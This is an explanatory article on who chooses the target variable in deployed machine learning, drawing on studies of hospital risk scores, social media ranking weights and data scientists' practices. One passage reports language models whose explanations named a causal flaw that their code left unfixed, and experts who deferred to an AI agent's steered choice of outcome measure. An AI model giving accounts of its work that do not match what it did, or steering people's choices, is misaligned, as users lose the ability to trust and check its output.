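# Who chooses the target variable in deployed machine learning, and how the choice is revised

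## What a target variable is and who can set it

A target variable is the recorded quantity that developers train a machine learning model to predict, or that they build a ranking system to raise. For a hospital, the target may be each patient's medical costs next year; for a lender, a payment 90 days late; for a court, a new arrest; and for a social media company, the number of comments on a post. A machine learning model learns patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones, so before training, somebody has to decide which column of the old records the model should learn to predict. That column usually stands in for something nobody recorded, and the two can differ.

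A hospital may want to find the patients most in need of extra care, so that a nurse can call them before they end up in the emergency room. Its records contain bills, diagnoses and test results, but no column for "need". The analysts could predict next year's bills, reasoning that sick people cost more, or they could predict new diagnoses or whether a blood test will come back above some limit. Any of these would give a working model, but the nurse would call somewhat different patients depending on which one the analysts chose. Patients who avoid doctors have small bills and few diagnoses however ill they are, and test results exist only for patients whose doctor ordered the test.

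The goal is what the hospital wants, in this case to find patients in need. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the hospital uses in place of the goal. The target variable is whatever the model predicts, and a label is the target's value for one case. If a patient's bills came to $14,200 last year, that patient's label is 14,200. Bills can be both proxy and target, as they are when the hospital predicts them to find patients in need. When the finance office predicts bills to plan next year's budget, they are the target but not a proxy, because bills are what the office wants to know. A model that misleads the nurse can therefore still be sound for the finance office.

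Researchers have several names for the gap between the recorded outcome and the one people want to measure. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list "target-construct mismatch" among the recurring shortcomings of prediction-based decision systems. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) classifies it as measurement bias and notes that a single label captures only one aspect of what people want to measure. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) calls it label bias, as when rearrest is recorded but reoffending is the outcome of interest. That paper also explains that social scientists long paid the problem little attention because they often assumed that the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise, which leaves many causal estimates valid. If the errors follow a pattern, a model can predict the recorded outcome well and the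 true one badly.

Some complaints about a target are complaints about the goal it serves. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes US universities that predict how large a discount will sway each applicant. One account it quotes suggests breaking a $20,000 scholarship for a needy student into four smaller ones for wealthier students, who will pay the rest of the tuition. If a university wants revenue, the target fits the goal well. A target that fit it more closely would not satisfy critics, because they object to the goal itself.

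### The target and the other choices

A little notation keeps the target apart from the other decisions in a project. Write X for the inputs (age, past visits, prescriptions), Y for the target and t for the decision threshold. The model f estimates

f(x) ≈ E[Y | X = x],

the average value of the target among past patients whose records look like x. The hospital enrolls a patient when f(x) is at least t. Analysts choose inputs when they fill in X, and they choose a model type when they decide what shape f may take. The threshold often follows from capacity: if the nurse can take on 200 patients, t is the score of the 200th. Lowering it lets in more people from the same list, in the same order.

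The hospital would like to know E[G | X = x], where G is need. More data, richer inputs and a better f improve the estimate of Y, but they don't bring Y closer to G. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows this with diabetes, using a US health survey that gave every participant a blood test. The paper counted a person as diabetic on the basis of a blood test or a doctor's diagnosis. Although the model's inputs included race and ethnicity, its risk scores did not match the true rate in each group, because its labels were an imperfect record of the disease.

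A company can also change a model's inputs without changing its target. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law about Evolv, a vendor whose software estimated which workers would soon quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but dropped it from the inputs because it knew that housing segregation ties distance to race. The software still predicted turnover, so the change did not address whether an employer ought to judge applicants by how long they will probably stay.

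Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *Measurement as Bricolage*. They define a prediction task as a mapping from inputs to a target, and problem formulation as the wider work of connecting that task to the organization's goals, including how staff turn predictions into decisions.

### Predicting one outcome and ranking by many

The hospital's model predicts one outcome per patient. A social media feed ranks a large pool of posts for each user, and its engineers usually predict many outcomes for each post and add up the predictions. Some platforms call the formula a value model. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) describes it as mainly a weighted sum of the probabilities that the user will click, comment, share and so on.

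Those clicks and comments are proxies too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that a company may care about advertising revenue or about users who keep coming back, but has no good way to trace either to one post at one moment. It does learn immediately whether the user reacted to the post.

The site X, formerly Twitter, has published its formula. The notes that X (2026) released with its code list fifteen predicted actions, from likes and replies to mutes and reports, and combine them as

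score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ),

where P is the predicted probability of an action and w its weight. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the two halves of this formula are different kinds of work. Estimating P is forecasting, and engineers can check a forecast against what users went on to do. Setting w is "a judgment made by the platform". In the 2023 version of the formula a reply carried a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so one reply was worth 27 likes. Records of past behavior can't show that 27 is the right number. It depends on what the company wants.

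The weights therefore belong to the target. X's revision of 2026 makes a convenient test. According to Li and Gao, the weights that X published in August cut replies from 13.5 to 5, and Social Media Today gives reposts and likes at 1 and 0.5, as before. Here are two invented posts, scored on those three actions alone:

| | Chance of reply | Chance of repost | Chance of like | Score, 2023 weights | Score, 2026 weights |
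|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 2% | 2% | 10% | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Post B | 0.5% | 5% | 30% | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The new weights move Post B ahead of Post A, though every forecast is the same. Negative weights can matter even more. Social Media Today lists the weight for a report as −234, so a 1% predicted chance of a report lowers a post's score by 2.34 points, more than a like and a repost would add together if both were predicted with certainty.

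Prediction and ranking overlap somewhat. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, YouTube ranks mainly by one number, expected watch time. And a hospital could make its prediction target a weighted sum of deaths, emergency visits and missed appointments, with weights of its own choosing. In practice, the larger difference is how much work a revision takes. Li and Gao say a platform can easily change its weights. A hospital that switches its target from bills to blood tests has to find test results for its past patients and train the model again.

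### Three ways a target can disadvantage a group

The choice of target also affects who bears the errors. Passi and Barocas describe three ways it can disadvantage a group, all taken from Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), a law article on discrimination by data mining.

- The outcome itself may be more common in one group than another. An employer who predicts turnover may turn away more applicants from a segregated neighborhood far from the office, because people with long commutes quit more often.
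- The records may capture the outcome less accurately for some people. Arrests stand in for crime, and they give a racially skewed picture of who commits it.
- The outcome may be harder to predict for some people from the data at hand. An employer with few older workers on file may get a model that recognizes a good young employee and misjudges a good older one.

If the outcome is unevenly spread across groups, the model may be perfectly accurate, and the remedy is to look for another target that would serve the employer just as well and exclude fewer people. If the outcome is harder to predict for one group, more data or better inputs may help. Anyone with sound labels can detect this second problem by calculating the error rate for each group.

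Faulty records are much harder to catch. Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups have diabetes, and that doctors have diagnosed 90 of them in the first group and 60 in the second. A model that predicts diagnoses perfectly will find only those 90 and 60 people, yet it will get a perfect test score because the test labels came from the same doctors. It will miss 10 people with diabetes in the first group and 40 in the second, and nothing in the hospital's files would show this. Passi and Barocas point out that when the same process mislabels training data and test data, the developers can't tell when the model is wrong. They need an outside measurement, such as a blood test given to everyone.

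The errors can also reinforce themselves. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* gives the example of factory workers who are watched unusually closely. Supervisors record more of their mistakes, and the higher count then seems to justify watching them even more closely.

Label-choice bias is the error against a group that results when a target tracks the goal less well for that group. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) traces the term to Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied an algorithm that predicted medical costs instead of medical need.

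### Who can hold the decision

In theory, the analyst often chooses the target variable. The lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) treat defining the target as the data miner's task, but warn that the proper definition is "frequently not obvious". In practice, more people within a company take part. Passi and Barocas, for example, watched a project manager and business analysts shape a target alongside the data scientists. Customers, regulators or lawmakers outside the company may also be involved. The table gives the usual position of each, though the details vary by organization.

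| Who | What they usually see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | The raw records, the candidate labels, the test results | The label's definition, and often the target itself before launch |
| Product manager | The business goal, the team's metrics, complaints from staff or users | Which outcome counts as success; the weights in a ranking formula |
| Executive | Summary results, costs, revenue | The goal, the budget for new data, whether the system launches |
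| Vendor | The code and the training data, but little of what happens after a customer acts on a score | The target, for every customer at once |
| Buyer | The scores, and its own records of what happened next | The threshold, how staff use the score, whether to renew; seldom the target |
| Independent validator | The documentation and whatever data the owner supplies | Nothing directly, but a refusal can hold up approval |
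| Regulator | Whatever the law allows it to demand | What is permitted; rarely the exact target |
| Legislature | Testimony, reports, public statistics | The outcome that a statute names |
| Public commission | Draft models, official data, public comments | The definition, within the limits of the statute |

Working closely with the data doesn't guarantee a good understanding of the goal. Product managers are judged on their own metrics, and Cunningham observes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams at internet platforms are often told to increase short-run engagement. A manager in that position has a reason to prefer a target that moves within weeks, regardless of how it affects users over a year.

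An employer that buys a hiring model can end up having to defend a target variable that the vendor chose. Under US employment law, as Barocas and Selbst described it in 2015, an employer whose selection method disproportionately harms a protected group has to show that the method is job-related. A court first looks at the trait the employer is seeking. If that trait has too little to do with the job, the defense fails, however well the model predicts the trait. A judge can therefore reject a target years after the vendor chose it.

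Regulators and outside researchers see less than insiders, and how much less depends partly on the company. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, and it lets regulators demand an explanation of the design. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) tested how much an outsider can learn from published code. It worked backwards from the user's timeline through a release of roughly 615,000 lines and found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. In other places the release showed the logic without the number used in production. For instance, X marks down posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and the code gives a default factor of 0.75, but the company can override it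 in production. An engineer at X could look up the actual factor, but an outsider can't determine it from the code.

The person who sees a fault may have no power over the target. The nurse in the hospital might notice within a month that her call list leaves out some of her sickest patients, while the people who can replace the target work for a vendor in another city and have never seen the list. The revision delay is the time from a target's first use to its correction, including the time it takes for her observation to reach them. For any system in use, we therefore need to find out who chose the target, who approved it, who noticed that it differed from the goal, and who could change it.

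## Turning a goal into something a model can predict

At a company that Passi and Barocas call CarCorp, several people shared the choice of target variable. A project manager set the goal, business analysts proposed most of the targets, and data scientists objected when the records were inadequate. One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at CarCorp's parent company for six months in 2017, conducting more than 50 interviews and taking more than 400 pages of field notes. The researchers saw similar dynamics in several other projects there, but picked the CarCorp project because it showed the work of choosing a target especially clearly.

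### From lead quality to a credit score

CarCorp sells car dealers the details of people who want to finance a car but have a poor credit score or a short credit history. The trade calls these people leads. Brian, the project manager, wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

His colleagues disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business. According to Ron, a business analyst, the business team narrowed this to how likely a person was to buy or finance a car once CarCorp had sent them to a particular dealer. Quality had become "financeability", and because every dealer had its own approval process, the task was now to match each person with the dealer most likely to finance them.

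The obvious target was the dealer's decision on past leads. CarCorp processed close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers reported which ones they had approved, and they had little incentive to. The data scientists said they couldn't match people with dealers using so little data. They told the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions, and in the meantime both teams looked for a substitute target in the data they already had.

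They settled on credit scores, which weigh heavily in a dealer's decision. US law prohibits CarCorp from obtaining a person's exact score without consent, and people have no reason to consent because CarCorp doesn't lend. Instead, affiliates and lending agencies supplied approximate ranges for about 10% of its leads. These ranges helped the analysts predict financeability, so the business team asked whether machine learning could predict the range for the other 90%.

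But the ranges differed between affiliates, so one might use 476–525 where another used 451–500. While Alex, a data scientist, was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested predicting only whether the score was above 500. According to market research and word of mouth in the trade, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval. Alex could now put overlapping ranges such as 376–425 and 401–450 in the same class.

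That left the band from 476 to 525, which straddled the cut-off of 500 and contained a great many records. A record in this band doesn't show which side of the cut-off the person is on, so it has no reliable label. Mistakes also matter most in this band, because CarCorp wanted to find people just above the cut-off. Alex tried many ways of separating the people above it from those below, but the best models were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

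The team tried adding free tax data by zip code, which didn't help. Experian, a credit bureau, sold richer data, but Alex couldn't tell whether it would improve the model without buying it first, and the team decided not to buy it. Two months later the project stopped. Alex blamed the data, while Ron thought the problem itself was too hard, because nearly everyone in CarCorp's records had bad credit, and people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that the records don't capture. By this time Ron was describing the project as a failure to sort people around a credit score of 500, and his description no longer included the question of what makes a good lead.

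Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, the decision for financeability, and financeability for quality. Each link can add errors that don't show up when the team tests the final model, as with the undiagnosed cases of diabetes in the previous section. If dealers approved 80% of people above 500 and 20% of those below, a model that perfectly predicted who scored above 500 would still be wrong about the dealer's decision for one person in five.

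Changing the target would also have changed which people dealers contacted. With dealers' decisions as the target, CarCorp could send someone with a score of 480 to whichever dealer was most willing to finance them. With the cut-off, it might never pass that person on, even if dealers had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching is fairer, because it would repeat dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, while the cut-off might lead dealers to consider people they would otherwise have ignored. The teams didn't explicitly debate these effects. Their choices followed from the available data, the cost of more data and the needs of the business.

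### What data scientists trade off

In late 2023, Guerdan and colleagues looked for the same kind of work elsewhere by interviewing 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. Each person described a past project and then worked through a hypothetical one, such as choosing a target for a model that finds students who are "academically at-risk". The researchers call this work bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand.

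The interviewees balanced five criteria:

- Validity is how well the target measures what the team wants to measure.
- Simplicity covers how easily the team can explain and maintain the model. A director at an education company gave up on predicting several outcomes at once because it made the essay-scoring software "flakier".
- Predictability is how accurately a model can predict the target from the available inputs.
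- Portability is how easily the definition transfers to another place. One data scientist used coarse veterinary records so that the model would work in different clinics.
- Resource requirements include the burden on other people. A data scientist at a math tutoring platform wanted more test scores but wouldn't recommend more tests, because they take time away from teaching.

Participants were stricter about some of the five criteria than others. Several had a hard minimum for accuracy. One would proceed only if the model reached an AUC of at least 0.7, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one at least 70% of the time. Nobody described a similar minimum for validity, and participants often accepted a somewhat worse measure to save money or keep the model simple. Guerdan and colleagues think this is probably because accuracy can be measured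 with one number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

### Five ways to change a target

When a target fell short on one of these criteria, the data scientists changed it. Guerdan and colleagues sort the changes into five strategies, and they classify CarCorp's move from dealers' decisions to credit scores as swapping, or replacing one outcome with another. One of their own interviewees, a researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, started with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. The new model was more accurate, but its inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the definition of the outcome, so it was unclear how much the model was really predicting. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

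Piggybacking means borrowing a formulation from earlier work. One data scientist proposed to predict whether university applicants would earn a grade average above 3.0, because other admissions teams had used that cutoff. Borrowing is quick and makes results comparable, but the borrowed choice may not suit the new project. The director of the essay-scoring team borrowed the field's most common accuracy measure, then found that a model tuned to it almost never gave the top score of six. Some students rewrote an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get a six. The director then chose a measure that left some chance of a perfect score.

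Teams can also combine several outcomes, which Guerdan and colleagues call composing. One data scientist wanted to measure the work ethic of new college students and defined it as

work ethic = GPA − E[GPA | test scores],

where GPA is the student's high school grade average and the second term is the average that a model predicts from standardized test scores. A student whose grades fall below the prediction gets a negative value. The data scientist also taught freshmen, and noticed that those with low values were more willing to copy homework. The values also agreed with who stayed in college and graduated. That is encouraging, though the gap between grades and test scores could reflect other things too, such as a school that grades harshly.

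Bridging helps when a good measure exists for only a few cases. The tutoring platform had reading test scores from a small fraction of its schools. Its data scientist trained a model to predict those scores from how students worked through an early lesson, checked its predictions against the actual scores, and used it to estimate reading ability at the other schools. The team could then see whether rewritten lessons helped weak readers.

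The last strategy, refining, keeps the outcome and adjusts its definition. A data scientist working with animal health records had no standard code for a disease such as diabetes in dogs. A vet read the clinical notes to find animals that the current rules had misclassified, and the two then revised the rules. They repeated this 20 to 30 times and stopped when the definition covered the main features of the disease, accepting that about 10% of cases would still be mislabeled.

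One team was building a model to flag patients at risk of celiac disease among everyone who visited a general clinic. The first version predicted test results well, but the data scientist then realized that only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results. The model had learned only from those patients, and the clinic would use it on everyone. The team found no workaround and dropped the project, although it was close to completion and other staff supported it. A team's options depend partly on what its members have studied, and the data scientist only later came across case-control methods, biostatistics techniques suited to exactly this kind of data.

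### Judging whether a target fits

The flaw in the celiac project didn't show up in any accuracy figure. The interviewees looked for such flaws by reasoning about the target and inspecting individual cases. Much of what they did corresponds to measurement theory, though few used its formal vocabulary.

Some participants asked what else could affect the outcome. In the invented health care task, the length of a hospital stay was one candidate measure of how sick a patient is. One participant objected that somebody might spend 12 hours in an emergency department because it was crowded or short of staff. Others compared several outcomes. A data scientist who wanted to know whether students were abusing the hints in a lesson found that wrong answers were weak evidence, because a student can try hard and still get the question wrong. Hint use together with response time was more informative. The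 tutoring platform's data scientist would also match the time scale to the size of the change, judging a small change by the results of a single question or lesson and a large one by results at the end of the year.

The checks on actual records were often quick. One participant compared the share of patients whose diagnostic codes indicated a disease with the share known from other sources. A large mismatch meant the codes were unsuitable as labels. The essay-scoring team printed out essays and asked former teachers on the staff to explain why each essay had received its grade. In a slower test, another researcher highlighted the parts of a medical record that a model had identified as relevant and measured whether this saved clinicians time.

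These interviews can show that a practice exists and how the people using it explain it, but not how common it is. We can't estimate how often projects fail from one abandoned project among 15 interviewees, especially as the researchers recruited through their own professional networks and people chose which projects to describe. Guerdan and colleagues also didn't test whether swapping or bridging produces better targets than the alternatives. They interviewed only data scientists, most of them experienced, so the accounts of clinicians, managers and teachers come only from their colleagues' recollections. The researchers note that finance and social media, which have different rules and more plentiful data, may work differently.

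### When software suggests the target

Trying out a new target used to take days or weeks of data preparation and training. Software can now do it in seconds, so a team can consider more candidates, but it also sees an accuracy figure for each. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested how this affects people's choice of target. They recruited 48 students who had studied some machine learning and asked them to imagine working in a university's student affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic. One task was to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy, and the other was to find students whose grades were slipping and offer them tutoring.

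Each task came with ten outcomes from a student survey. Participants could use one outcome or join two with "or", which gave them 55 candidate targets (10 single outcomes and 45 pairs). The researchers picked the outcomes so that the most relevant were the hardest to predict. The mental health list included both "frequently feel worried about mental health" and "frequently washing hands".

Each participant used two of four versions of the software. The first made no recommendations and trained a model for whatever target the participant built. The second ranked all 55 candidate targets by relevance, which it estimated by comparing each target's wording with that of the goal. The third ranked them by sensitivity, the share of students with the outcome whom the model identifies. The fourth used both measures and listed the candidates on the Pareto front first, meaning those that no other candidate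 beat on one measure without doing worse on the other.

People who saw the ranking by sensitivity chose targets that were about 1.3 standard deviations less relevant than those chosen by people who saw either version that displayed relevance. Their models were also 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations more sensitive. More surprisingly, participants without any recommendations did nearly the same. On average, they began with relevant targets and moved toward ones that were easier to predict as the software reported the sensitivity of each attempt. Guo and colleagues call this performance bias.

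The participants didn't seem to notice. They rated their final choice as moderately relevant under all four versions. One participant saw that some candidates had higher sensitivity, gave them more thought and decided "there's a reason that this could be relevant".

The main result is partly circular, because the researchers graded relevance with the same score that two versions of the software displayed. When they repeated the analysis with a score based on participants' own comparisons of pairs of targets, the gap between the ranking by sensitivity and the versions that displayed relevance shrank to about 0.8 standard deviations but remained statistically significant. The gap between no recommendations and the combined version fell just short of significance (p = 0.066). The evidence that a ranking by accuracy leads people away from the goal is therefore stronger than the evidence that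 they stray from it without recommendations. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that students with 15 minutes per task may be easier to sway than a clinician who knows the patients.

An earlier version of the study, by Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025), had only 20 participants but gives a better sense of what people gave up. When software ranked candidate targets by accuracy, the average accuracy score rose from 0.737 to 0.773, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the share of relevant themes that the chosen targets covered fell from 57% to 45%.

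Many analysts now also ask a language model to write the analysis, so the target may be set without anyone discussing it. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a problem that is easy to miss. Staff on a child-welfare hotline want to know how likely a child is to be referred again if they don't investigate. But the records include children whose families staff did investigate and perhaps help, which may have prevented a second referral. In the notation of the previous section, a model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], while the staff need E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome without an investigation. One remedy is to train only on the cases that staff did not investigate, which works if the recorded inputs capture whatever led staff to investigate some cases and not others.

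When the prompt described the data but not this problem, the six older models never wrote suitable code for the child-welfare task. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 23% of their answers. In another 57%, they mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt included a few sentences about how an investigation affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, 448 of the newer models' 450 answers were suitable across this task and similar ones in health care and employment, compared with a little over half of the older models' answers.

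An analyst who reads the explanation but not the code could easily miss the mistake. People may also defer to the software about what to measure. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favor.

### Keeping a record of rejected targets

A short written record would make this drift easier to see. Before opening the data, the team should start the record with the goal, in words that a nurse or a car dealer would recognize. The team should also describe what staff will do with the predictions and what happens to people in the meantime, since those details helped the language models. It can then list every candidate target it can think of, including measures it doesn't have. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) suggests also listing outcomes that the model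 must not end up predicting, such as race or a different outcome from the one intended.

When the team drops a candidate target, it should note who proposed it, why it failed and what would make the team reconsider it. The table below shows how CarCorp's record might have looked. The first three columns follow Passi and Barocas's account, and the last is an inference from it.

| Candidate target | Proposed by | Why the team moved on | What would bring it back |
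|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, or whether the dealer has the right car | Various colleagues | They agreed only that a good lead brings the dealer business | Evidence that either one predicts sales |
| The dealer's decision to finance the person | Business team | Few dealers reported their decisions | A discount for dealers who report them |
| Credit score range | Business team | Known for about 10% of leads; the ranges overlapped | The same ranges from every affiliate |
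| Credit score above 500 | Business analysts | The 476–525 band straddled the cut-off; models barely beat a coin flip | Exact scores, with consent |

A manager reading down the last column might well ask why CarCorp didn't pay for the dealers' decisions, which are closest to the goal. That question is harder to ask when the reasons are scattered across meetings. Passi and Barocas quote an earlier warning that teams make many of these decisions early and quickly, before anyone knows whether the system will work, and rarely revisit them. The record is also useful after launch. If a nurse reports that the model is missing sick patients, whoever investigates can see which other targets the team considered and check whether the obstacle to using them still exists.

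The team also needs a condition for stopping. Guerdan and colleagues recommend setting a minimum for each criterion before starting. In several projects, they saw signs of "standard erosion", in which participants gradually relaxed their standard for validity to gain accuracy or simplicity. A minimum gives the team a reason to stop when no candidate meets it. For example, CarCorp might have agreed in June to end the project unless a certain number of dealers had shared their decisions by August. The team would probably have stopped at about the same time, but it would have spent the summer trying to get the data it was missing.

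### How much to decide in advance

Measurement theory in the social sciences assumes that researchers define a concept, then design a measure for it, and only then collect data. Many also pre-register their studies, publicly committing to an outcome before running the analysis. Some researchers want developers of predictive models to likewise fix the target before training. The experiments by Guo and colleagues support this, since a person who has already committed to a target can't drift toward an easier one.

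Guerdan and colleagues reply that data scientists seldom get to collect new data for a project. They have to work with what a hospital or school has already recorded and learn by trial and error what those records can support. Requiring them to commit to a target first would be "akin to blindfolding the bricoleur". At the start, nobody at the tutoring platform would have written down "performance on an early lesson" as a measure of reading ability. The idea came from a colleague's work, and it succeeded. Data scientists in another study that Guerdan and colleagues cite also worried that pre-registration would stop them from adjusting a target when they ran into a problem.

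This is a good argument against freezing the target, but a weaker one against freezing the goal. The tutoring team knew from the start that it wanted to help weak readers, and it could tell that the early lesson was a reasonable stand-in because some schools had given a proper reading test. Its data scientist said that with unlimited access to data, the team would have collected test scores for everyone. So the workaround depended on a small amount of careful measurement. CarCorp had few such measurements to check its credit scores against, and its definition of a good lead changed every time the data ran out.

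When deciding how imperfect a measure to accept, a team should also consider what happens to the people the model misjudges. The tutoring team's data scientist accepted an imperfect measure because it only informed changes to lessons, but would have held a model for university admissions to a higher standard. For a decision like admissions, a team with no direct measure of its goal should collect one for at least a sample of cases before training a model.

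## Comparing candidate targets before choosing one

A team with several workable targets can train a model on each and compare the people the models select. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) makes this comparison for software that US hospitals were already using to choose patients for extra care. It uses one hospital's records, including the software's scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health.

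### Why the software predicted cost

The hospital ran a care-management program that gave patients with complex needs a dedicated nurse and extra primary care appointments. Places were expensive, so the hospital used the software to rank patients. The records covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile went onto the program's list automatically. For those at or above the 55th, the software sent the patient's doctor some background and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

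The model learned from insurance claims. Its inputs were a year of diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and bills, along with age and sex but not race. Its target was the patient's total medical costs in the following year.

Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable target. The program was partly meant to save money, and the patients with the largest future bills might offer the largest savings. Sicker patients also tend to cost more. Cost was also convenient to use. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that it appears in many data sets and needs no cleaning.

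Most of the field had also chosen cost as the target. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools by how accurately they predicted cost. Nonprofit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models. By industry estimates, such tools scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. With R for the score and Y for the target, this means

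E[Y | R = r, Black] = E[Y | R = r, White].

The researchers first compared the later costs of Black and White patients with similar scores, and the model did well. Black patients averaged $5,147 and White patients $4,995 at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores. An auditor who didn't question the choice of cost as the target would probably have ended the audit after this check.

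They then replaced Y with a measure of health, the number of chronic conditions active in the following year. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score. Earlier research suggests that the difference in blood sugar control alone would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates.

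The two results fit together because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The average gap was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 among those with the same specific illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, work and child care, and that mistrust and doctors' prejudices also play a part. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

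The model correctly predicted the lower spending, so a more accurate model of cost would not have helped. To estimate how much the error affected the program's list, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could be expected to achieve this, because the simulation used conditions that doctors recorded after the software had produced its scores.

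### One set of records, three targets

The researchers then trained three models of their own, using the same inputs and training method and changing only the target. They again left out race. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

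For each model, they took the 3% of patients with the highest scores and calculated how much of each outcome this group went on to account for:

| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

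A random 3% of patients would account for about 3% of each outcome, so all of these models are useful. Each one does best on its own target. If a hospital switched its target from total costs to chronic conditions, the 3% of patients it selected would account for about a quarter less of its future spending and about 40% more of its patients' illness. The Black share of those selected would nearly double.

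Whether that is a good trade depends on what the program can do. According to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, care management prevents the crises that put people in hospital, but spending on primary care and home help goes up, and overall spending doesn't fall. For a hospital that wants to prevent crises, the column for avoidable costs therefore matters more than the one for total costs. In that column, the model trained on avoidable costs does best. The model trained on chronic conditions is half a percentage point behind the one trained on total costs, a difference that could be due to chance. So this hospital could reasonably choose either avoidable costs or chronic conditions as its target, but would have little reason to choose total costs.

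The researchers also give a formal test of whether the choice of label matters to a group. Let R be the score from a model trained on target Y, and R′ the score from a model trained on another target, Y′. Set the thresholds t and t′ so that both models select the same number of people. The test asks whether

P(Black | R > t) = P(Black | R′ > t′).

The shares here are 14.1% and 26.7%, so the choice between total costs and chronic conditions changes who gets help. The test doesn't show which target is better, because either list could be the skewed one. Equal shares wouldn't prove fairness either, since two targets built from the same bills could be skewed in the same way. To decide between targets, the team needs a separate measure of the goal, such as the blood tests.

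A team that looked only at accuracy could easily miss all this, because the best and worst models in the table differ by three to four and a half percentage points on any one outcome, while the Black share differs by 12.6 points.

### Two repairs that leave the target alone

Keeping the cost target and relying on doctors to correct the list, since they know the patients, did little at this hospital. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from among those with similar scores. That difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

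Adding more inputs may not help either. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* shows that when the target is a biased proxy, an extra input can improve predictions of the proxy and worsen predictions of the true outcome. The paper's main example is neighborhood and arrest, but the same reasoning applies to hospitals. Suppose two patients had the same bills last year, and one of them lives two hours from the nearest clinic. People who live far away use less care, so a cost model that includes distance as an input will give that patient a lower score. But that patient was probably the sicker of the two, because they used as much care despite the two-hour drive.

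The paper proves a version of this for a model whose prediction is linear in the extra input. If, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, the extra input rises with the true outcome and falls with the proxy, or the reverse, leaving it out gives better predictions of the true outcome. A team can calculate the extra input's correlation with the proxy from its own records, but it usually has to assume the correlation with the true outcome.

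### What the company and the regulators did

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company already held this data, so it could probably have made the comparison before anyone outside asked.

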